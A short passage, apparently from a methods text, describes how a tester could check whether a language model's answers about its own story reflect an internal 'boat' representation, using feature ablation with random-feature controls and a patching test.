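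Suppose instead that the neutral counts are 61 and 15, and that they hardly change with the framing. The model is then distinguishing its own story from the other, but it may only be recognising its own style. With access to the weights, the tester can give the model its own story, unchanged, and remove the "boat" features at the end of sentence 6 as the model reads. The tester identifies these features from other texts about boats, not from the model's answers about planning. If the count falls from 61 to 30, and removing random features leaves it near 61, the answer depends on an early state that represents boats. The tester still needs the patching test from the previous section to find out whether that state also helped to put the boat in the story.
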